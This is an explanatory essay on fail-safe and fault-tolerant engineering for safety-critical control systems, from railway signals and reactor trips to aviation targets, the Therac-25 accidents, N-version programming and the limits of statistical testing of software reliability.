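# Fail-safe requirements for control software, and the licence clauses that exclude nuclear, aviation and weapons use

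## What fail-safe and fault-tolerant mean, and how hardware achieved both

Control software runs a machine or plant by reading sensors, computing a response, and moving valves, rudders or switches. Where a wrong move can kill people, engineering standards require that failures do no harm and that the builder provide evidence of this. Most software is not built this way, and many vendors say so in their licences. They commonly describe the product, in wording familiar from the 1996 licence for the Java programming language, as "not fault-tolerant" and not meant for nuclear plants, aircraft or weapons. Lawyers read this as a contract term, but an engineer would read it as a technical statement with a definite and rather narrow meaning. Engineers had largely settled that meaning while working on equipment with no software in it, such as railway signals, reactor trip circuits and the safety switches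 of bombs.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the definitions that most computer engineers use. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

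A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, can control a railway signal. If two of its contacts weld together, that is a fault. It may have no effect for days, because the contacts ought to be closed anyway, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. When the relay's coil loses its current, the contacts should part but stay closed, which is an error. If the signal then shows green to a driver who should see red, that is a failure.

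Fault tolerance is the ability to keep working correctly when a part is faulty. A second relay with its contacts in series with the first would provide it here, since either relay could then break the circuit. A product that is "not fault-tolerant" therefore has no means of working correctly once a part has failed. Fault tolerance doesn't determine how often parts fail, so a product without it may still run for thirty years.

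The phrase also doesn't specify what happens after the failure. Avižienis and colleagues treat reliability (continuity of correct service) and safety (absence of catastrophic consequences) as separate attributes, and the two can conflict. For example, a railway signal stuck at red is safe but unreliable, because it no longer shows when the line is clear.

A safe state is a condition of the controlled equipment in which it can do no serious harm, such as a shut-down reactor. Equipment is fail-safe if a failure leads to the safe state without anyone having to act. It is fail-operational if it keeps working after a failure, because stopping would itself be dangerous. *Fail-Safe and Fault-Tolerant Design* (1996), a passage of the US Department of Energy's safety standard for fusion plants, sets separate requirements for fail-safety and fault tolerance. Items that protect workers and the public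 must be fail-safe, with no exception for feasibility, while systems must "also, to the extent feasible, be tolerant to faults".

People have long used these words loosely. H. W. Hadaway, a signal engineer at London Transport, complained to fellow engineers in *Fail Safe* (1967) that the term "fail safe" had no generally accepted definition, and that sales literature was "generously assigning" it to equipment that did not merit it.

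Failures also differ in their cause. A random failure comes from wear or chance, as when a coil burns out or a spring cracks. Nobody can predict which coil will fail next, but an operator with a few thousand of them can measure the failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the designer of a signal circuit forgot about a siding, the signal will wrongly show green every time a train comes out of that siding, and a new copy of the circuit will do the same.

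### Machines that can stop and machines that cannot

Fail-safe design is enough only if the equipment can reach a safe state. A train can, because it can stop, and so can the train behind it. In outline, the designer only has to make every likely failure tend to stop the train. This causes delays, which passengers tolerate.

An aircraft at cruising height has no safe state it can reach by shutting down. Switching off the flight controls because one of them has failed would cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The controls have to be fail-operational, so they need fault tolerance. This requires more channels, a way to choose between them, and more evidence that the whole arrangement works.

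A reactor's shutdown can be fail-safe because the chain reaction can stop within seconds. But the fuel goes on giving off heat from radioactive decay for a long time afterwards, so the cooling must be fail-operational. Criterion 17 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, part of the US licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires on-site power supplies that still work if one component fails, along with two physically independent lines from the grid.

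### Signals that fall to danger

Railway engineers adopted fail-safe design early, after first trying a design that was not fail-safe. In 1870 the American inventor William Robinson installed an automatic signal at Kinzua, Pennsylvania. According to the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), which draws on Robinson's own account, a passing wheel pressed a lever that closed an electric circuit, and the current set the signal to danger. Another lever further along the line set it back to clear.

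The signal worked, and the railway was satisfied. Robinson then looked for weak points. If a train broke in two, the front half would clear the signal while the rear half still stood on the track. A train coming in from a siding would never touch the lever. Worst of all, if a wire broke or the battery ran down, the signal would show "all clear" to every train.

Robinson's answer, which he patented in 1872, was to turn the arrangement round, so that current held the signal at clear and gravity took it to danger:

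1. Insulated joints divide the track into sections of about a mile.
2. A battery at one end of a section sends a weak current along one rail, through a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail.
3. While that current flows, the relay stays closed and keeps the signal at clear.
4. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. The current takes the short way through them and the relay drops open.
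5. A counterweight pulls the signal to danger.

A cut wire, a flat battery or a broken rail also stops the current, so it has the same effect as a train. Failures of this kind, which had previously produced a false "clear", now produced a false "danger".

Gravity alone could not always return a signal to danger. At Abbots Ripton in England in 1876, the signalman set the signal correctly, but snow had frozen the arm at clear in the slot of its post, which Railway Wonders of the World calls "failure to danger". Hadaway describes the British safety relays in use by the 1960s, which had large bearings and were built to last thirty years. Their moving part fell open by its own weight, and their contacts paired carbon with silver because two metal contacts can weld together. By Hadaway's figures, rail travel in Britain in 1964 killed 0.22 passengers per billion passenger-miles, against 12.6 for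 cars and taxis, though signalling is only one reason for the difference.

More usefully, Hadaway showed the limits of fail-safe design. He drew a deliberately bad circuit, such as a designer who cared only about saving electricity might produce, which drew current to show red instead of to show green. A single broken wire would give a false green, and Hadaway called the circuit "quite impracticable". But it had one advantage over the proper circuit. If damaged insulation let stray current leak in from a neighbouring wire, the bad circuit would show red, whereas the proper one would show green.

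So the standard design is safe when a wire breaks or power is lost, which are common failures, but stray current, which is rare, can make it unsafe. Engineers guarded against stray current by other means, such as cables with an earthed lead sheath, so that a damaged wire would touch the sheath and blow a fuse. Rusty rails were another gap, since a train may not connect them properly. So was a burnt-out red lamp, because a dark signal gives no protection unless the driver notices it. "Fail-safe" always means safe against a particular list of failures, and Hadaway conceded that there could be "no absolute measure" of it.

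### Reactor trips and the single-failure criterion

Reactor designers used the same principle. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods drop into the core and end the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip. Loss of power to the trip system therefore inconveniences the electricity company but does not endanger the public.

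In 1971 the US Atomic Energy Commission made this into a rule. Criterion 23 of its design criteria, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers the protection system, the equipment that detects trouble and shuts down the reactor. The system must "fail into a safe state", or into another state that the applicant has shown to be acceptable, if it is disconnected, loses electric power or instrument air, or is exposed to harsh surroundings such as extreme heat or cold, fire, steam, water or radiation. These conditions include, in effect, Robinson's broken wire and flat battery. Allowing another acceptable state leaves room for equipment that has no obvious safe way to fail.

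Criterion 23 does not protect against a pressure sensor that jams at a normal reading, because the sensor still has power and a sound connection. It would keep reporting normal pressure while the real pressure climbed, so the protection system also needs fault tolerance. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure cause the loss of the protection function. Under this rule, called the single-failure criterion, the designer assumes that any one component may fail, however unlikely that is, and shows that the safety function, the action that brings about the safe state, still happens.

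The criteria count several failures that follow from one occurrence as a single failure. If a burst pipe soaks three cabinets and all three stop working, the design has to survive the loss of all three. Criterion 24 also requires the protection system to be separate from the control system that runs the reactor day to day. If both relied on the same sensor, one bad reading could make the control system push the reactor into an unsafe state and also prevent the protection system from shutting it down.

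### What a voter gains, and what a shared cause takes away

The usual way to meet the single-failure criterion is to use several channels that vote, each with its own sensor, wiring and power supply. With three channels, the reactor trips when at least two signal a trip.

Tripping the reactor when any one of the three channels signals an emergency would catch real emergencies better, but a false alarm in any channel would then shut down the plant. If each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a given week, the plant would trip needlessly in about 3 weeks out of 1,000. Under the two-out-of-three rule, two channels would have to raise false alarms in the same week, which would happen in about 3 weeks out of a million. Two-out-of-three voting still works if any one channel fails, whether it raises a false alarm or misses a real emergency. Technicians can also take a channel out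 for testing while the reactor runs, which Criterion 21 requires the design to allow.

Now for real emergencies. Suppose that each channel fails to respond once in 1,000 demands, so that p = 0.001, and that the channels fail independently. The voter misses an emergency if exactly two channels fail or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000002998

That is about 3 in a million. Three rather ordinary channels have become more than 300 times better than one.

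This result depends heavily on the channels failing independently. If 5% of each channel's failures instead have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a flood, a technician who miscalibrates every sensor in one afternoon, or a wrong figure in the shared design, the voter cannot correct for them because no healthy majority remains. These common-cause failures contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The other 95% of failures remain independent and contribute 3 × 0.00095², or a bit under 3 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, nearly eighteen times the figure for fully independent failures.

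The obvious remedies help less than one might hope:

| Arrangement | Missed demands per million, all failures independent | Missed demands per million, 5% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 53 |
| Two out of four | 0.004 | 50 |
| Two out of three, each channel ten times better | 0.03 | 5 |

A fourth channel adds almost nothing when failures can share a cause. Making each channel ten times more reliable cuts system failures only tenfold, whereas independent failures would have fallen a hundredfold. Reducing the 5% of failures that share a cause would help more. Engineers therefore put channels in separate rooms, on separate supplies, and use diversity, which means designing the channels to do the same job in different ways so that one mistake does not defeat them all. One channel might measure pressure and another temperature. Criterion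 22 calls for such techniques "to the extent practical".

The Atomic Energy Commission knew about this weakness. Its notice introducing the criteria, *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, listed important matters that did not yet have specific requirements. One was "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in protection systems. The Commission had a clear rule for the failure of a single part but had not settled on one for a mistake shared by every copy. The item is still on the list in the text in force in August 2026, though the nuclear regulator has since dealt with parts of the problem elsewhere.

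### Where the one-in-a-billion target comes from

Aviation cannot fall back on a trip, so it uses the word "fail-safe" differently. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance to aircraft makers, fail-safe design means assuming that any single element will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and making sure that the result is not catastrophic. Its listed techniques include backup systems that keep the function going, separation of those systems from each other, warnings to the crew, and procedures for the crew to follow. Most of this is fault tolerance in the sense used above. A railway engineer and an aircraft engineer could therefore agree that a product must be "fail-safe" but expect quite different designs.

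Once everything depends on backups, someone has to decide how many are enough. The answer was a number, and its derivation is short. The FAA traces it to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents at the time happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, as opposed to weather, crew or structure. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour, which became the ceiling for a new design.
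3. Checking the sum over every possible system failure was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share.
4. 10⁻⁷ divided by 100 is 10⁻⁹: one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for each such condition.

Every input is a round number, and the 100 is plainly an assumption. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts instead from about four systems-related accidents per 10 million hours, and presents the 10⁻⁷ as a deliberate improvement on that record. Both derivations reach the same target, which is best understood as a policy decision supported by some arithmetic.

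*Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024) quotes a worked example of the target from a 1982 handbook by E. Lloyd and W. Tye. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 300,000 hours annually. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic conditions together, the fleet would experience one once in 30-odd years, which Lloyd and Tye thought close to "virtually never". Fleets have since grown. Ladkin counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service, and at the same usage they would reach 10 million hours, the time in which one such condition is expected, in about three years. The FAA has still kept the Concorde values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, and it states that the values are not accident-rate goals.

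People often quote the FAA's 10⁻⁹ figure without its two conditions. First, no single failure may be able to bring the aircraft down, even if the calculated probability is below 10⁻⁹. Second, any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense", and expects applicants to look for whatever could defeat it, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike, leaking fluid or a specification mistake shared by all the channels. Without that work, the very small number obtained by multiplying small probabilities means little.

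### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must meet both demands. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, states that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The chapter emphasises that the first requirement, reliability, is distinct from the second, safety.

The first weapons met the "never" requirement easily. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it in flight, so the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion before then. Cold War readiness ended this practice, and later weapons left the factory complete. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, count 32 accidents involving US weapons between 1950 and 1980. None produced even a partial nuclear detonation, but two, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and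 Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material widely. An accident could also resemble an attack. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell away and one came down under its parachute, much as it would have over a target.

Two months after Thule, Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the weapons laboratories, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation before the launch signal arrives. The limits, reprinted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), are one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions and one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as fire, lightning or a crash.

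The older safety analyses could not support figures like these. According to Plummer and Greenwood, engineers had built elaborate probability models on the assumption that a damaged weapon would disable itself, because solder would melt and break the circuit or a short to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and charred insulation can make a connection as easily as break one. Designers therefore have to build in a fail-safe response deliberately.

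The design that replaced this uses barriers. Sandia Laboratories (1972) laid out the approach in a working paper. An "exclusion region" encloses the parts that can set off the weapon and keeps out electrical energy, so that unpredictable behaviour in the rest of the weapon matters little in an accident. Energy for an authorised detonation enters through strong links, which are rugged switches that work like combination locks. Each lets energy through only after it receives one particular pattern, often 24 steps long, which lightning or a stray current is most unlikely to imitate. On most strong links, a single wrong step jams the mechanism. A weapon normally has two strong links. One needs a pattern that a human must enter and that the weapon does not store. The other typically responds to the motion of a genuine flight to the target.

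Any barrier fails in a hot enough fire, so the designers add a weak link, a part that fails early and without which the weapon cannot work. It is often a capacitor made of materials with a low melting point, placed near the strong link so that both are exposed to the same heat. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock, because the weak link fails long before the strong link softens. The weapon is then permanently inert. This is fail-safe design in Robinson's sense, using heat instead of gravity.

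Wolfgang also describes a simplified weapon with three switches in series, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being on when it should be off. Multiplying these gives a one in a billion chance that all three are on when they should be off. Wolfgang assumes that an accident destroys the most delicate switch, which leaves two strong links and a chance of one in a million. Nobody could verify a single switch that reliable, because it would take tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, far more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons themselves. Testing can verify a rate of one in 1,000, so the design combines several switches that each meet that rate.

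Putting the switches in series makes the "always" requirement harder to meet. If each of the three switches also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to work on a valid order, the weapon would fail about 3 times in 1,000. These chances add up because one failed switch is enough to stop the weapon, whereas the chances of a switch closing by mistake multiply because all three would have to do so.

Multiplying the failure probabilities, like relying on a voter, assumes that the parts fail independently. If 5% of the failures of two strong links struck both at once, the pair would fail about 51 times in a million, roughly fifty times Walske's limit. The designers therefore use two different types of mechanism. Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998, when computers were already flying airliners, that strong links were still mechanical because mechanical devices are predictable.

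## Why the hardware methods do not carry over to software, 1975 to 1993

A program does not wear out, and its instructions do not change from one run to the next. Software failures are therefore systematic. They come from mistakes in the program, and every copy contains the same mistakes, so two computers that run the same program on the same readings will fail together.

The European rocket Ariane 5 failed in this way on its first flight, in 1996. A guidance program tried to store a number too large for a 16-bit space, and the computer crashed. Control passed to a backup computer, but it had already crashed because it was running the same software, as Huffman (2019) points out in *Safety Threats from Electronic Products*. The flight failed after 37 seconds, at a cost of $370 million. In the voting arithmetic for hardware, a shared cause behind 5% of failures removed most of the gain from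 three channels. Three copies of one program share the cause of every software failure, so using three channels gives no gain against those failures.

### Copies that vote, and a backup from another company

Computers also break, so copies that vote are still useful. In the 1970s NASA funded SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an aircraft computer designed by the research institute SRI International. Several ordinary minicomputers ran the same tasks, compared their results and outvoted any machine whose result differed. This protected against a burnt-out processor but not against a mistake in the tasks themselves, because all the machines would produce the same wrong answer. SIFT's designers tried to solve part of this problem by proving mathematically that its own software was correct.

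The Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, had a different remedy. During launch and landing, four of its computers ran identical software from IBM. A fifth ran a smaller program that Rockwell had written separately. An astronaut could hand control to the fifth computer by pressing a button, though no crew ever had to. The backup contributed to a two-day delay of the first launch, when a timing mistake kept it from synchronising with the other four computers.

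Any safeguard in software is more software, which can contain mistakes of its own. In January 1990 a telephone switch in New York reset itself during a routine test and then sent neighbouring switches two messages less than a hundredth of a second apart. Their software could not handle messages so close together, so they reset too and sent out similar messages. By Huffman's account the fault was in an error-handling routine. The resets spread through 114 switches, and AT&T lost half of its long-distance service for nine hours. Until then, such switches had reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year.

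### The Therac-25

Meanwhile, some designers were removing the hardware that had guarded against software mistakes. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It treated shallow tumours with a spread-out beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it drove a much stronger electron beam into a target to produce X-rays. A turntable put the right equipment in the beam's path, and the main danger was that the machine would fire a full-strength beam with the wrong equipment in place.

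An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that physically keep a machine from operating in a dangerous configuration. Its computer only added convenience to hardware that could work without it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer wrote that software over several years, building on the code of a still older machine.

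In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that software does not degrade through wear or fatigue. Software does not degrade in this way, but that is no reason to expect the program to be correct in the first place. AECL also put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

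Eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses. The best-documented cases happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. In March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little. She pressed the key to proceed, because the machine often stopped and no harm had ever come of it. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. The same fault injured another man at the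 centre in April, and he died within three weeks.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, but the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, did so with the operator's help, after practising her keystrokes until he could type them fast enough.

The Therac-20 provided a nearly controlled comparison. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. The physicist Frank Borger traced this to the students' unusual ways of editing their entries, which triggered the same bug as at Tyler. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because its protective circuits kept the beam off.

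A different bug caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero, and it added one to that counter on every pass. The counter was one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it went back to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes. The patient was due to receive 86 rads and may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

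AECL had already drawn up corrections for the Tyler bug when officials at the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that they could not rely on the software alone, because they could not find every way it might fail. AECL eventually added a circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable and a hardware interlock. In September 1985, after the second accident, a consultant had recommended an independent check on the turntable. AECL had instead modified some switches and software, and claimed this improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude".

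The case for hardware interlocks is strong wherever a simple device can detect danger and stop the machine, but their use has continued to decline. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

An aircraft has to keep flying if its software fails, so it needs something else to control it, usually more software. This made diverse programs attractive. In N-version programming, which dates from the late 1970s, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. If the versions fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, much as they do for relays.

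Engineers were using a cautious form of the method by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed for long enough. A Swedish railway system in the Gothenburg area turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. Neither system needed a way to determine which program was right, because each had a safe response to a mismatch. Some advocates went further and argued that individual versions could be less reliable if a voter chose among their outputs, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

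All of this depended on independence, which Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against fifteen geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out common mistakes.

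Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million. If radar picked up one unusual event every ten minutes, a million cases would equal about twenty years of service.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test cases, and eight failed together on two of them. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

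Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Two of the versions with this mistake failed 231 and 37 times, and all 37 failures of the second coincided with failures of the first. The shared mistakes examined at first all appeared at both universities, so they did not come from a single classroom.

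By the same counts, a single version failed on average on 702 cases in a million. In a set of three picked at random from the 27, at least two would fail together on about 37 in a million. A voter would therefore have cut the failure rate by a factor of 19, a worthwhile improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy. The experiment's obvious weakness is that most of the programmers were students with less than a year's work experience, writing programs of at most about a thousand lines. However, the version by the group's most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson wrote that the method's reliability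 might fall short of the theory and that designers of life-critical systems should hold off using it until there was more evidence, but they did not conclude that it was useless.

### Why separate programmers fail together

Programs written by people who have never met can still fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) give a reason in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They consider all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. θ(x) is near zero for easy inputs and larger for hard ones.

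If someone picks two programs at random and independently, the chance that both fail on a given input x is θ(x)². To get the overall chance, average this over the inputs that arise in use:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the versions failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would equal the squared average. The variance adds to this, and it is zero only if all inputs that arise in use are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and separately written versions will fail together more often than if they were independent, even if the teams have had no contact.

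The addition can be very large. Suppose that versions fail with probability 0.1 on the same 1% of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs on average, and multiplying the rates for two versions gives one joint failure in a million. But all the failures occur within that 1%, where both versions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The true joint failure rate is 1% of 0.01, or one in 10,000, a hundred times the predicted rate. A two-out-of-three vote among such versions would fail about 280 times in a million, while the hardware formula gives 3 in a million for channels of the same individual reliability.

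Voting can even make errors more likely. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a majority of three versions gets it wrong about 65% of the time, because the faulty versions tend to outvote a correct one.

Designers can improve matters by having the teams work differently, for instance with different languages and test methods, because an input that is hard to handle with one method may be easy with another. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain that a covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It measures whether the same inputs are hard under both methods. The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair would be more reliable than if the versions failed independently. Popov and Littlewood think this is unlikely in practice, although in their account the original result is the worst case.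 They also point out that running two versions against each other and fixing the discrepancies makes each version more reliable but can leave the mistakes they share.

Cost was the other obstacle, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. Language models have lowered that cost, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many implementations of a specification. Eckhardt and Lee's result applies whether people or models write the programs. If all the versions come from one model, θ(x) is the proportion of that model's programs that fail on x, and generating more of them does not lower θ(x) for the hard inputs. Versions from several models are closer to forced diversity, if the models tend to fail on different inputs.

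### How long a test would have to run

Assumptions about independence would matter less if engineers could measure the reliability of the finished system directly. Two papers from 1993 concluded that they could not do so for the most demanding targets: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from NASA, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

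Butler and Finelli argue that a program can have a failure rate, even though it is either right or wrong on any particular input. Its mistakes are fixed, but nobody can predict when an input will trigger one, so from outside the failures look random.

The required length of test follows in a few steps. Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). An engineer who wants to show that the true rate is no worse than λ has to run the test long enough that a worse program would very probably have failed. If α is the accepted risk of being fooled, then e^(−λt) must be no more than α, so the shortest possible test is:

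t = ln(1/α) / λ

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.6. When failures are rare, the same calculation is a close approximation for demands instead of hours.

| Target | Failure-free evidence needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10 million demands | 46 million demands |
| 1 failure per 100,000 hours | 460,000 hours, or 53 years |
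| 1 failure per 10 million hours | 46 million hours, or about 5,250 years |
| 1 failure per billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years |

The last row shows aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition. Running many copies at once shortens the wait in proportion, but 10,000 copies would still take more than fifty years. Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

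These are also the best cases, because they assume that the program never fails during the test, that somebody would notice if it did, and that the test inputs arise in the same proportions as in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress the last condition because a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. A change of use can introduce inputs that the test hardly covered.

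Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If a program has run for t hours without a failure, an observer who began with no opinion about its failure rate should give it an even chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, the observer should give the program a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours and only a 10% chance of getting through the next 9,000.

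Finding and fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the process much. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total running time nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers find the most frequent bugs first, and the remaining ones seldom show up. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program to the failure rates required in aviation and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Each fix may also introduce a new bug, and then some of the earlier evidence no longer applies.

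Testing also can't establish that several versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Researchers could run them for a hundred years, probably never see a joint failure, and conclude that they were independent. They would then calculate a joint failure rate several hundred times lower than the true one. Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted independence for fairly unreliable programs, but no experiment of feasible length can confirm independence for very reliable ones.

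Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that seldom receive new inputs and can be tested quickly. If the target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and each test lasts a tenth of a second, software that receives ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing, but software that receives one a month would need 16 days. Flight controls receive inputs far too often to qualify. A reactor trip system comes closer, because real emergencies are rare and each one counts as a single demand. Simulating a few thousand realistic emergencies is expensive but possible, so testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands.

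In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues from such possibilities that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can. He accepts that this will not always be practical and expects standards to omit it for that reason. He worries that engineers who only follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

### Prior belief, perfection and proof

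The testing formula uses only the test results. An assessor usually knows more, such as that a careful team wrote the program and that reviewers checked every line. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account, but the assessor needs a basis for the belief held before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have believed the odds were about even before the test began.

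In a later method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates with the least favourable full set of beliefs that fits them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous fault and has no opinion about how often it would fail otherwise. The program then handles 4,600 test demands without failing. A program that failed often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed extremely rarely would carry little risk on the next demand. The worst case is in between, at about one failure in 4,400 demands, and gives a chance of failure on the next demand of about 1 in 117,000. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get a much higher chance, 1 in 4,600.

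A defensible belief of this kind makes the same test worth about twenty-five times more, but it still falls short of the extreme targets. The 90% assessor would need some 39 million failure-free demands to bring the figure down to one in a billion.

The 90% in this example is a probability of perfection. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, came to regard this as the natural way to express what good development achieves. Careful design, review and proof aim to leave no faults, so they are evidence that a program may be perfect. They provide very little evidence about whether an imperfect program fails once in a million hours or once in a billion.

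For a whole fleet, being 90% sure that a program is perfect is more useful than it sounds, because it limits the chance of ever seeing a failure to 10%. Littlewood and Strigini noted in their 1993 paper that a rate of one failure per billion hours also gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over thirty years. But being 90% sure of perfection is not equivalent to that failure rate, because nothing limits how soon or how often an imperfect program would fail.

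Considering the chance that a program is perfect also avoids the problem Eckhardt and Lee identified. Suppose that a complex main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, which 46,000 tests could show, and that a very simple backup has a 99% chance of being perfect. Both can fail together only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. An assessor who knew both figures could multiply them to get at most one joint failure in a million demands. But the assessor is unsure of the figures, and if both channels rest on the same specification, a reason to doubt one figure is likely to be a reason to doubt the other.

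A figure of 90% or 99% is also hard to justify, though a company's record might support one. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion who sees a method succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight perfect products in a row would justify 90%, and 98 would justify 99%. This assumes that the next product resembles the others and that someone has solved the original problem of establishing perfection for each earlier product.

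Formal proof looks like a better source of evidence. An engineer writes the specification in mathematical language and shows, usually with a computer's help, that the program meets it for every possible input. For the property proved, this is stronger evidence than any number of tests. A proof could catch a mistake like the Yakima counter, which skipped the turntable check on one pass in 256, if the specification required that check on every pass.

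In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two difficulties with proving programs correct. A proof may contain an error, although they expected better techniques to reduce this problem greatly. The more stubborn difficulty is that a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Even a flawless proof will not reveal a hazard that the specification omits. This matters in practice because Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 accidents unusual in involving coding errors. They wrote that most computer-related accidents came from requirements that left something out or mishandled some condition in the environment.

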